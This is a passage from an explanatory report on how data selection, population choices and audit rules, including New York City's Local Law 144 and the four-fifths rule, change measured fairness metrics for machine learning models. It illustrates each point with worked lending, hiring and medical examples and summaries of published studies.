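The 85% comes from yes-or-no judgements about imagined uses, so it does not measure how far any metric is off. The same paper does calculate how far metrics on these datasets could move. The datasets are also not all independent. COMPAS appears twice, once for any reoffending and once for violent reoffending, and two of the education datasets are companion files on students of mathematics and Portuguese.

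### Who is in the Adult dataset

Adult, one of the three datasets set aside for having no real decision, is among the most popular in the field. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996 as a machine learning benchmark, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 algorithmic fairness papers that had used the dataset.

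The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page lists four conditions for inclusion: age over 16, income over 100, weekly working hours above zero, and a survey weight above one. The condition on hours removes retired people, unemployed people and full-time carers. A fairness result on Adult therefore applies to people in work, not to all adults. The survey weight estimates how many people in the country each respondent represents. Many analyses count every row once, so their results describe the 48,842 respondents, not the American workforce.

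Ding and colleagues traced the data to a supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, and rebuilt a slightly larger version with 49,531 people. They could not match the survey-weight variable exactly, which probably explains the extra rows.

They also examined the $50,000 cut-off, which 24% of earners overall exceed, but only 12% of Black earners and 11% of women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. An ordinary logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, so comparing accuracy makes the model seem to favour the groups that earn less.

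The cut-off determines who counts towards the true positive rate, although it removes nobody from the dataset. For women, that rate is calculated from roughly one in nine. When Ding and colleagues varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000, the size of the demographic parity and equal opportunity violations changed substantially, as did the apparent success of methods for reducing them.

### The same model under different evaluation choices

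Analysts can also reach different results from the same dataset. Simson and colleagues found seven combinations of dataset version, protected characteristic and method of grouping people in nine papers that used the Portuguese bank's marketing data. Some papers compared customers by age, others by marital status or job, and those that used age split it in three ways.

To test whether this mattered, they trained 13 models under each of the seven set-ups and ranked them twice, once by predictive performance and once by fairness (the gap in equalized odds). The performance rankings mostly agreed across set-ups, with an average rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means identical order. The fairness rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, close to no relationship. Some disagreement is expected, since fairness by age and fairness by marital status are different questions. The problem arises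 when readers treat the results as interchangeable because the dataset has the same name.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, evaluated each of 61,440 models in 28 ways. The models predicted which Americans on low incomes had public health insurance. Each evaluation either compared white people with everyone else or compared every racial group separately, either kept or excluded certain small groups, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 combinations.

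The fairness score was again the gap in equalized odds, which runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One model scored 0.638 when the evaluator used everyone and kept the races separate, but 0 under another choice. The paper calls searching for a favourable choice "fairness hacking".

The 94.51% figure probably overstates how much the choice of population matters for large groups. With the races kept separate, the score is the largest gap between any two races, and the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. A group with only a few members can easily have a true positive rate of 0% or 100% by chance. Merging the small groups removes that noise, but it can also hide a real difference.

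Simson and colleagues propose computing the score under every defensible choice and publishing all the results. This makes it harder to report only the best result, though someone still has to decide which choices are defensible. Simson (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, reports that asking laypeople to help choose was particularly effective at preventing analysts from leaving out groups.

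### What bias-audit laws accept as data

When the law requires an audit, it may also settle some of these choices. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the city's Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first law of its kind in the United States. Under the law, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, as Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*. They must also publish a summary of the results and give notice that they use the tool.

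The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued the final rules in April 2023, with enforcement from July, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The rules have an auditor calculate the share of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two that the tool selects. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share scoring above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The calculation uses no information on who would have done the job well, so it is close to a test of demographic parity. The law sets no minimum ratio.

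The rules normally require historical data, meaning data that employers collected while using the tool on real candidates, so the sample includes only people the tool assessed. At the firm that women avoid, the impact ratio would be 1.0, and the 900 women who didn't apply would not appear in the audit. The ratios also exclude candidates of unknown sex or race, but the auditor must report how many there were. The auditor may leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives the reason, the group's size and its selection rate.

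Several employers may pool their data, but an employer that has used the tool may rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. Even then, the pooled ratio can hide a disparity at that employer. Suppose a large employer assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects half of each, while a small one assesses 100 men and 100 women and selects 40 of the men and 20 of the women. The pooled selection rates are 49.1% for men and 47.3% for women, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.96. At the small employer alone, it is 0.5. Pooling different jobs can have the same effect. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

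If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the rules allow test data from another source. The summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how they obtained the test data. The rules do not require the people in the test data to resemble the employer's applicants.

The law was still in force in late 2026, after a period of weak enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner and more money and staff, and WilmerHale told businesses in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement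 from it in general. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither the changes at the department nor the new law alters which data an audit may use.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their providers to look for and reduce biases as part of managing their data. Jafta and colleagues complain that laws of this kind require audits but give little guidance on how to judge the evidence.

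### Borrowing another population

An auditor without access to a company's records may have to question its model using data on other people. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, studied how wrong the answer can be. They measure the distance between two populations, α, as the largest difference between the shares of the two that fall in any one category of people. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. They prove that there are populations at distance α, and a model, for which

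|μ(borrowed population) − μ(true population)| = α

where μ is the fairness gap the auditor wants to know. The error in such cases is linear in the distance, so doubling the distance doubles the error.

The theorem shows only that an error of this size can occur. The error in a particular audit may be smaller, and it can also exceed α. For example, two populations might each have a minority that makes up 10% of the people. Half of the minority have long credit histories in the first population and none do in the second, but the populations are otherwise the same. The distance between them is only 0.05, because 5% of the people differ. A model that approves people with long histories and refuses those with short ones would approve 50% of the minority in the first population and 0% in the second, so an audit that uses one population in place of the other can misstate the gap by 0.5. Borrowed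 data are especially risky for small groups because a slight change in the whole population can be a large change within the group.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also ran an experiment with census data. A model trained on Californians predicted who earned more than $50,000, and its true gap in positive predictions between men and women was 0.01. The auditor then tried each of the 50 other territories in the dataset as a substitute for California. On average, the estimated gap was off by about 0.13. The researchers treat a gap above 0.2 as a failure, so an auditor using data from Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho or Utah would have wrongly failed the model. With most of the other territories, the auditor would have correctly passed the model, but on the basis of an inaccurate estimate.

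They take the limit of 0.2 from the "80% rule", but that rule concerns the ratio of two rates, not their difference. A ratio of 0.8 equals a difference of 0.2 only if the higher rate is 100%. If the model gives 40% of men a positive prediction, the rule allows women's rate to fall to 32%, a difference of 0.08, which is smaller than the average error in the experiment.

When Ding and colleagues trained models on one state and tested them on another, the fairness measures could rise or fall, so an auditor can't correct a result by subtracting a typical error.

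Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company run its model on some of its own records and give the auditor a protected copy. The company either adds random noise, which the auditor can correct for, or generates artificial records that preserve the relationships between group, outcome and prediction. This solves the problem of the borrowed population if the company's records cover the right people, but a company that supplies the sample for its own audit has an interest in who is included.

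### One threshold for different populations

American regulators use the 80% rule, better known as the four-fifths rule, to pick out employers for closer examination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to Californian guidance from 1972. By one account, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The federal agencies that adopted the rule in 1978 said it was "not intended as a legal definition". Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, but several fairness software packages use the rule as a general measure of discrimination.

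A fair process will fail a fixed-ratio test more often in some populations than in others. Suppose the firm that women avoid hired by lottery, giving each of its 500 male and 100 female applicants a 10% chance. One sex's hiring rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's in about half of these lotteries. That would happen about 3% of the time with ten times as many applicants, and about 4% of the time with the original numbers and a 50% chance of selection. Flagging every ratio below 0.8 would therefore single out the small, selective employer far more often, although all three lotteries are equally fair.

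The make-up of each group also affects the result, even when chance plays no part. A lender might approve 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 40% of those with short ones, whatever their group. In a town where 50% of men and 40% of women have long histories, it would approve 65% of the men and 60% of the women, a ratio of 0.92. In a town where 80% of men and 40% of women have long histories, it would approve 80% of the men and 60% of the women, a ratio of 0.75. The lender applies the same rule in both towns but passes in only the first. The ratio doesn't show whether the second town's result is unfair.

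Jafta and colleagues tested the portability of thresholds for decisions such as lending, where outcomes may cluster by neighbourhood. Their measure compares pairs of people with similar merits who live in different places. A pair counts against the system if the worse outcome goes to the person living where the protected group is more concentrated. Even a fair system produces some of these pairs by chance, so its score is above zero. Jafta and colleagues call the range of scores a fair system would produce the "reference distribution", which is unrelated to the term "reference population". This range depends on who lives where, who is comparable with whom, and how common bad outcomes are.

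They compared two ways of setting the threshold. In the first, the auditor simulates many fair cities, finds the score that only 5% of them exceed, and applies that number everywhere. In the second, the auditor works out what a fair system would score in the city under audit. The auditor fits a model of fair decisions to that city's data, uses it to generate B new sets of outcomes for the same residents, and scores each set. The system's p-value is then

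p = (1 + number of generated scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

and the auditor flags the system if p is 0.05 or less.

In simulated cities, mostly with 800 residents, the borrowed threshold flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems instead of the intended 5%. Calibrating on each city's own population reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.2%. The problem with the borrowed threshold became relatively worse in larger samples, because more data reduce the effect of chance within a city but not the differences between cities in what a fair system would score.

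The second method requires the regulator to make a moral judgement, before anyone sees the outcomes, about how much geographical clustering a fair system may show. When the model of fair decisions allowed for no legitimate clustering, the audit flagged 15.9% of fair systems. If the model allowed every pattern, discrimination that follows the protected group's geography would count as legitimate.

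The figures come from simulations with one particular measure, so they don't show how often real audits go wrong. The method also caught only 22.4% of unfair systems in the main test, compared with 27.4% for the borrowed threshold, so passing such an audit is poor evidence that a system is fair. Recalibrating doesn't add back people whom earlier filters removed. If a city's file contains only approved borrowers, the new threshold is right for them but not necessarily for all applicants.

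## Which fairness metrics change under which kind of selection

A filter that keeps people out of a dataset changes some fairness metrics but not others. Which ones change depends on what determines who is left out: a person's group, their outcome, the model's prediction about them, or their other features. Throughout this section, the model stays the same and only the people in the test data change.

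### One rule for every rate

Each rate behind a fairness metric is the share of people in a particular set who have a particular property. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the model approves. Precision, the rate that predictive parity equalizes, is the share of people the model approves who repay.

Let r be the rate in a group's full population. If a fraction s₁ of the people with the property get into the data, and a fraction s₀ of those without it, the rate in the data is

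r × s₁ / (r × s₁ + (1 − r) × s₀)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of people with the property divided by the number without it:

odds in the data = odds in the full population × s₁/s₀

Selection does not change a rate when people with and without the property are equally likely to be included, no matter how many people it removes. When people pass through several filters, each filter has its own ratio between the two groups' chances of being included, and these ratios multiply.

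In a hypothetical group of 1,000 loan applicants, 500 would repay. The model has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, so it approves 400 of the people who would repay and 100 of those who wouldn't. Its approval rate is 0.50 and its precision is 0.80.

If inclusion depends only on group, the data might include a random half of these applicants. Every count would halve, but every rate would stay the same, apart from chance variation. Metrics that pool the groups can still change. Overall accuracy, for example, gives more weight to the group with more records.

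Suppose instead that half of the people who would repay are missing, whatever the model predicts for them. The model approves 200 of the 250 who remain, so the true positive rate is still 0.80. The false positive rate doesn't change either, because nobody who would default is missing. But the approved applicants are now 200 who would repay and 100 who would default, so precision falls to 0.67. The approval rate falls to 300 out of 750, or 0.40.

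If we instead start from the full population and drop half of the people the model refuses, precision stays at 0.80 because all 500 approved applicants remain. Only 50 of the refused applicants who would repay are left, so the true positive rate rises to 400 out of 450, or 0.89. The false positive rate rises to 100 out of 300, or 0.33.

For selection on features, suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants have long credit histories.

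| | Would repay | Of whom approved | Would not repay | Of whom approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 400 | 360 | 100 | 60 |
| Short history | 100 | 40 | 400 | 40 |

Dropping half of the applicants with short histories changes all four rates, because the model treats these applicants differently from the others and they repay at a different rate.

| Who is missing | People left | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
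|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A random half of the group | 500 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Half of those who would repay | 750 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Half of those the model refuses | 750 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Half of those with short histories | 750 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.83 |

The same reasoning gives the general pattern.

| Inclusion depends on | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity and equalized odds | Predictive parity | Calibration |
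|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Group and outcome | Can change | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Group and prediction | Can change | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Group and features | Can change | Can change | Can change | Unchanged if the score is the true probability of the outcome given the features and group |

"Prediction" in the table means the decision to approve or refuse. If inclusion depends on the underlying score, calibration does not change, but precision can change because the approved people in the data may have higher or lower scores than approved people in general.

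A fairness metric compares two groups, so it also matters whether selection works the same way in both. If s₁/s₀ is the same in both groups, selection can change the size of a gap between their rates but can't create or remove one. For example, if refused applicants in both groups are half as likely as approved ones to get into the data, true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60 become 0.89 and 0.75, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

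Demographic parity can fail even when the selection rule ignores group. Suppose a second group also has 1,000 applicants, but only 200 would repay. The model approves 180 of those 200 and 320 of the other 800, so its approval rate is 0.50, the same as in the first group. If half of the people who would repay are missing from each group, the rate falls to 0.40 in the first group and 0.46 in the second. The gap appears because people who would repay make up a larger share of the first group, and of its approved applicants.

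### Selection on the outcome

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, reach the results in the group-and-outcome row while studying a different problem. They consider a hospital whose model met equalized odds in 2019. A disease then became more common in one group but not in another. They assume that within each group, sick people still have the same mix of features as before, and so do healthy people. Selecting people for a dataset by group and outcome likewise changes how common the outcome is in each group and nothing else.

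They prove that both error rates carry over exactly in this situation, for any score and any cut-off. The approval rate does not, because

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where p is the prevalence of the outcome in the group, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. In the worked group, losing half of the people who would repay lowers p from 1/2 to 1/3. The approval rate changes by TPR − FPR, here 0.6, for each unit of p, so it falls by 0.10. A model that separates good and bad risks well therefore has a less stable approval rate than one that barely separates them. Precision also depends on p, as Chouldechova's formula implies, but not in a straight line.

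Asiaee and Aryan also show that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences only if the change in p multiplied by TPR − FPR is the same in both groups, which would be a kind of coincidence.

In the researchers' simulated data, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 however much the prevalences changed, while the demographic-parity gap rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled the Adult income data to give the two groups different prevalences. An unadjusted model had a demographic-parity gap of 0.149 when the prevalences were 20% and 25%, and 0.216 when they were 8% and 45%. Because the researchers built these datasets to meet their assumption, the results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence of how often real selection works this way.

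The COMPAS file is a better test because nobody designed it to test the rule. ProPublica mistakenly kept 998 reoffenders, which made inclusion depend on the outcome. Removing them multiplies the odds of reoffending among Black defendants by about 0.72. Under the rule, the odds that a high score is correct should shrink by the same factor, and they did. For white defendants, both factors are 0.67. The error rates hardly changed.

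An evaluator who is confident that selection worked this way can report equalized odds directly from the data. They can also recover the approval rate if an outside source gives the true prevalence. In the worked group, this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, the original rate.

### Selection on the prediction

In medicine, selection on the prediction is called verification bias. A scan may suggest cancer, but only a biopsy can confirm it or rule it out, and doctors mostly order biopsies for people with abnormal scans. According to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out patients who had no biopsy makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. Sensitivity is the true positive rate and specificity is one minus the false positive rate, so this matches the group in the worked example, where the true and false positive rates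 both rose.

The distortion can be large. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a hypothetical screening programme for 500 people.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had biopsies, sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and specificity is 35 out of 60, or 58%. If those people are typical of everyone with the same scan result, cancer is present in about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans. Across all 500 people, sensitivity is then 57% and specificity is 91%. Precision is 67% in both calculations.

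The corrected sensitivity is imprecise because the estimate of 50 missed cancers comes from only five patients. If there had been three, the estimate would be 30 missed cancers and the sensitivity would be 69%. As the paper's title says, the usual corrections are inadequate when a study has few false negatives.

If doctors follow up normal scans more readily in one group than in another, a scan that works equally well for both groups would appear to have different error rates. Uneven follow-up can also hide a real difference.

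In an extreme case, a lender tests its current model only on loans the model itself approved. With no refused applicants in the data, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 100% in every group, so equalized odds holds whatever the model does. The lender can learn the model's precision from these data, but nothing about its error rates.

Loans approved by an earlier model or a loan officer fit this row less well, because the old decisions only partly agree with the new model's. The features row applies if the officer used only recorded features. If the officer also relied on unrecorded impressions, inclusion may depend on the outcome even among people with identical records.

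### A fair model can show a gap

Favier and colleagues prove that selection can mislead an evaluator who uses demographic parity, even when the model is perfect by their fair-world standard. The metric is attractive to evaluators who distrust the recorded outcomes because it doesn't use those outcomes.

They assume that inclusion depends only on a person's group and true outcome. For each group a, let

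δₐ = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

which says how much likelier people with the good outcome are to get into the data. Their Theorem 5.2 states that, for people with any features x,

odds of Y = 1 in the data, given x and a = δₐ × odds of Y = 1 in the fair world, given x and a

The same equation holds for the group as a whole, without x. The version with x extends the odds rule by showing that the multiplier, δ, is the same for every kind of person in the group. When half of the people who would repay are missing from the group in the worked example, δ is 1/2. The odds of repayment then halve from 400:100 to 200:100 for people with long credit histories, and from 100:400 to 50:400 for people with short ones.

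The mix of people has also changed. The data now hold 300 people with long histories and 450 with short ones, because people with long histories were more likely to repay and so more likely to go missing. This kind of change explains Theorem 6.4, which compares the group's fair-world repayment rate with the average true probability of repaying in the fair world among the people in the data. The average is above the group's rate if people who repay are more likely to get into the data, and below it if they are less likely. The exception is when the features carry no information about the outcome, because selection then doesn't alter the mix.

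In the worked group, a score that uses only credit history would correctly give 0.8 to people with long histories and 0.2 to people with short ones. Over the full 1,000 it averages 0.50. Over the 750 in the data, it averages

(300 × 0.8 + 450 × 0.2) / 750 = 0.44

The proof uses a fact about curves. A probability t in the data corresponds to a fair-world probability of t / (δ + (1 − δ)t). Plotted against t, this bends upwards when δ is above 1 and downwards when δ is below 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a bending curve differs from the curve's value at the average, and the direction of the bend gives the direction of the difference. (The printed proof defines δ upside down at this step, but the theorem is correct.)

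Theorem 6.5 compares two groups. Suppose that statistical parity holds in the fair world, so equal shares of both groups would repay. Suppose also that selection works against people who would repay in one group, and in their favour, or not at all, in the other. Then a model that predicts the fair world perfectly still shows a demographic gap on the data, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. If the second group in the example is complete, its average score is 0.50 and the gap is 6 points. (If selection pushes both groups in the same direction, the effects may cancel out or may not.)

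Under these assumptions, a gap of zero on these data is a bad sign, because the model would have to overestimate the first group's chances of repaying or underestimate the second group's. The assumption that features affect inclusion only through the outcome would fail for a bank that screened applicants by credit history.

### The same models on biased and unbiased test sets

Researchers have tried to observe these effects by deliberately biasing a dataset. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld et al., 2018) describes an early attempt, which used records of Americans scored on how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services. The researchers kept only white people's records and reassigned the race labels at random, so that the two groups started out alike. They then removed 20% of the high scorers and 80% of the low scorers from the group labelled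 white, and kept everyone labelled Black. All six of their fairness metrics, including equal opportunity, showed more bias afterwards.

The team trained a new model on each version of the data, so their results combine a change in the model with a change in the test. The invariance table therefore does not rule out a change in equal opportunity, even though inclusion depended on race and on which side of the outcome's cut-off a person fell.

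Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, separated the two by testing each model on a biased and an unbiased version of the same test set. They used four student datasets to predict who would pass a course.

| Dataset | Students | Share male | Male pass rate minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese-language course | 649 | 40.9% | −5.7 points |
| The same course, with some passing girls removed | 532 | 50% | 0 |
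| Open University science and technology course | 7,040 | 81.7% | −2.5 points |
| Open University social science course | 7,632 | 11.6% | −2.6 points |

Since the gaps are small, they treated the original data as the fair world, with male students as the disadvantaged group. They then removed people in three ways, at intensities of up to 90%:

- random selection removed male students regardless of their results;
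- self-selection also removed only male students, but those with low marks were more likely to go, as when women with modest qualifications don't apply for jobs in male-dominated fields;
- malicious selection removed male students who had passed and female students who had failed.

Legast and colleagues tested models from three learning algorithms, with and without eight methods for reducing bias. They measured accuracy, demographic parity, equalized odds and two metrics of individual fairness.

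Random selection made a negligible difference, as expected from the group-only row. Self-selection made demographic parity look better than it was. The male students left in the test set were the stronger ones, so the models predicted more passes for them. Malicious selection made demographic parity look worse, because it left too few men who had passed and too few women who had failed.

Malicious selection can make a model that treats two groups exactly alike appear to favor one of them. Suppose the groups are identical, and half the people in each would repay. If someone removes half of the people who would repay from one group and half of those who would default from the other, the approval rates become 0.40 and 0.60, a gap of 20 percentage points. The true positive rate is still 0.80 in both groups, and the false positive rate is still 0.20.

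In the experiment, however, equalized odds also changed, though less than demographic parity. Under self-selection, this happened because inclusion depended on marks as well as on passing or failing. Narrow failures were overrepresented among the men who failed and stayed in the data, and a model is more likely to mistake them for passes. Suppose that 100 men fail, half of them narrowly, and that a model wrongly passes 30% of the narrow failures and 10% of the others. Its false positive rate is 20%. If selection then removes 10 of the narrow failures and 40 of the others, the rate rises to 26%. The group-and-outcome row doesn't apply because, among people with the same outcome, those who left differed from those who stayed.

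Malicious selection depended only on group and outcome, so it could not have changed the underlying error rates. Chance is the likely explanation. Legast and colleagues define the equalized-odds gap as the larger of the absolute differences in true positive rates and false positive rates, so small samples inflate it. They also split each dataset into five parts and tested on one part at a time. Each test set for the Portuguese course therefore contains about 10 girls who failed, and malicious selection removes nine of them at the highest intensity.

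If a model's true false positive rate is 20% for both sexes, the measured difference averages 14 percentage points with ten boys and ten girls, and 32 points with ten boys and one girl. Even in the larger science and technology course, only about 13 of roughly 130 failing women would be left. Averaging over the five test sets doesn't cancel the error, because each tends to overstate the gap.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the gaps between groups are statistically biased in this way, particularly when some groups have very noisy rates. It offers a corrected estimator and warns against using the bootstrap naively to measure uncertainty, since resampling the data adds noise that a simple correction doesn't account for. Scarce outcomes and unequal group sizes can also affect how likely a measure is to show perfect fairness. *Properties of fairness measures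 in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) compared six measures and found that only two had a nearly constant chance of showing perfect fairness as the proportions of outcomes and groups changed.

Switching from demographic parity to equalized odds won't always help, because the right choice depends on what is wrong with the data. Legast and colleagues also ran the test with wrong labels instead of missing people, lowering male students' marks so that some passes became fails. This skewed equalized odds but didn't affect demographic parity, which doesn't use the labels.

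Selection distorted the test results more than it harmed the models. With plenty of data and informative features, models trained on heavily selected students still performed well on the unbiased test set, except when selection was extreme. Some of these good models appeared unfair on the biased test set, while models with a demographic gap near zero there were unfair on the unbiased set. Someone choosing a bias-reduction method by its results on the biased data could easily have picked a harmful one.

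These are simulations on student records, and removing up to 90% of a subgroup is more extreme than most real selection. The direction of the effects follows from the arithmetic and should hold elsewhere, but their size probably won't.

### Reading the answer from a causal graph

The invariance table shows whether a given model's measured rates change under selection. Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs to work out a related problem, whether a model developed on selected data will be fair in the full population. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. They add a node S for inclusion in the data, with arrows into it from whatever affects inclusion.

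Their rules concern Bayes-optimal models, meaning models that return the exact probability of the outcome given their inputs. A model that is optimal on the selected data is also optimal in the full population if, among people with the same inputs, the outcome is unrelated to inclusion. On the graph, this means that the inputs block every path between S and Y, a condition called d-separation. If Z stands for the inputs, then

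P(Y | Z, S = 1) = P(Y | Z)

For a model that uses both the features and the person's group, the results are as follows.

| Inclusion depends on | Does a score mean the same in every group? | Does it equal the true probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Features, group or both | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome only | Yes | No |
| Outcome, plus features or group | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

In the middle column, calibration means that the groups have the same calibration curve, which Pfohl and colleagues call sufficiency. The last column uses a stricter definition of calibration.

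Some of these results were checked in a simulation, with models trained on 50,000 selected people and tested on 20,000 people from the full population. In one case, selection kept 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it, which doubles the odds of the outcome in both groups. A score of 0.50 from a model trained on the selected data then corresponds to a true probability of 0.33 in the full population, regardless of group.

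In another case, selection kept 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of those with it in the first group and only 25% in the second. By the odds rule, a score of 0.50 then means a true probability of 0.62 in the first group and 0.76 in the second. The model would still appear calibrated for both groups when tested on the selected data. The calibration curves in the simulation matched the theory's predictions.

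If the model doesn't use group as an input, the table holds only when people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Otherwise, the same score may correspond to different outcome rates in different groups in the full population, whatever inclusion depends on.

Error-rate criteria are harder to guarantee. Pfohl and colleagues use a strict version called separation, in which people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group, so equalized odds holds at any cut-off shared by all groups. They find that optimal prediction ensures separation only when the outcome produces the features in the same way in every group, as when a disease causes the same symptoms in men and women. The model must also not use group as an input.

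They add that inclusion must not depend on group, but this condition seems unnecessary. If sick men and sick women have the same symptoms, and healthy men and healthy women do too, then any model that uses only symptoms will have equal error rates for men and women in the full population, whoever was in the training data.

This is compatible with the finding that selection on group and outcome doesn't change whether a model satisfies equalized odds. A model that has equal error rates in data selected this way also has them in the full population. But optimal models usually don't have equal error rates, so knowing that a model is optimal gives no assurance that its error rates are equal.

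*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which fairness metrics carry over from one population to another, whatever the model's quality. Demographic parity carries over if the features the model uses have the same distribution within each group in both populations. For equalized odds, the distribution must match among people with the same group and outcome. For equal opportunity, it must match only among people in each group with the favourable outcome.

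The flu example shows that the effect of selection on error rates depends on which features the model uses. The sites where people are tested differ in their proportions of adults and children and in how reliably staff measure temperature. A model that uses temperature to predict who has flu can have different error rates at different sites. A model that uses only age group and exposure to the virus has the same error rates within each age group at every site, because neither difference between the sites affects how exposure relates to flu. An evaluator should therefore check which of the model's inputs differ between the people in the data and the people outside it, and can disregard a difference that affects only a feature the model doesn't use.

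An evaluator can check the condition for demographic parity by comparing features, if records exist for both populations. Checking the conditions for the error-rate criteria also requires outcomes from the population outside the data. These outcomes are usually missing, so the evaluator has to justify the conditions from knowledge of how people got into the data.

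## When past selection leaves a model unfair to the same people, and when it does the reverse

Developers use selected data to build a model and to correct it for fairness, so past selection can change the model as well as the test. Kallus and Zhou prove that if earlier decision-makers were harsher on one group, a model built from their records can be harsher on it too, even after a developer has corrected the model. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that a model can instead become more favourable to a group as the decision-makers become more biased against it. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the decision-makers used information that is missing from the data.

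### A correction that works only in the data

Kallus and Zhou start from Hardt and colleagues' method for satisfying equal opportunity. The developer takes a score, such as an estimated chance of repaying, and sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates match. A lender's developer has to choose the cut-offs using past borrowers, but the lender applies them to everyone who asks for a loan. Any gap in true positive rates that reappears among applicants is residual unfairness.

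The arithmetic is easier with false negative rates, here the share of creditworthy people the model refuses. Suppose a lender used to approve 60% of creditworthy applicants with long credit histories, men and women alike. It approved 35% of creditworthy men with short histories and 15% of creditworthy women with short histories. Its new model refuses 10% of creditworthy people with long histories and 60% of those with short ones.

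| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants with long histories | 700 | 500 |
| Creditworthy applicants with short histories | 300 | 500 |
| Past borrowers with long histories | 420 | 300 |
| Past borrowers with short histories | 105 | 75 |
| False negative rate among past borrowers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False negative rate among all applicants | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The model passes the test on past borrowers, but among all creditworthy applicants it refuses 25% of the men and 35% of the women. The old lender had turned away most of the women with short histories, the people the new model gets wrong most often. This gap of 10 percentage points violates equal opportunity, even though the model treats a man and a woman with the same history alike.

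Proposition 1 in the paper gives the general rule. Let θₐ be the cut-off for group a, and let Δₐ(θₐ) be the group's false negative rate in the data minus its rate in the population. If the developer has equalized the two groups' rates in the data, then in the population

true positive rate of group a − true positive rate of group b = Δₐ(θₐ) − Δ_b(θ_b)

With men as group a and women as group b, this is (0.20 − 0.25) − (0.20 − 0.35) = 0.10. The proof is a subtraction in which the two equal rates cancel. So data can misrepresent both groups without distorting the comparison between them, provided the error is the same size for each.

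### Disparate benefit of the doubt

Kallus and Zhou then give a condition, which they call disparate benefit of the doubt, under which the gap will go against the group that the old decisions disadvantaged. In its strong form, the creditworthy applicants from group a in the data have lower scores than creditworthy members of group a in general, because the old lender approved even the weaker ones. Those from group b have higher scores than creditworthy members of group b in general, because the lender took only the best. Δₐ is then zero or positive at every cut-off and Δ_b is zero or negative, so any residual gap must go against group b.

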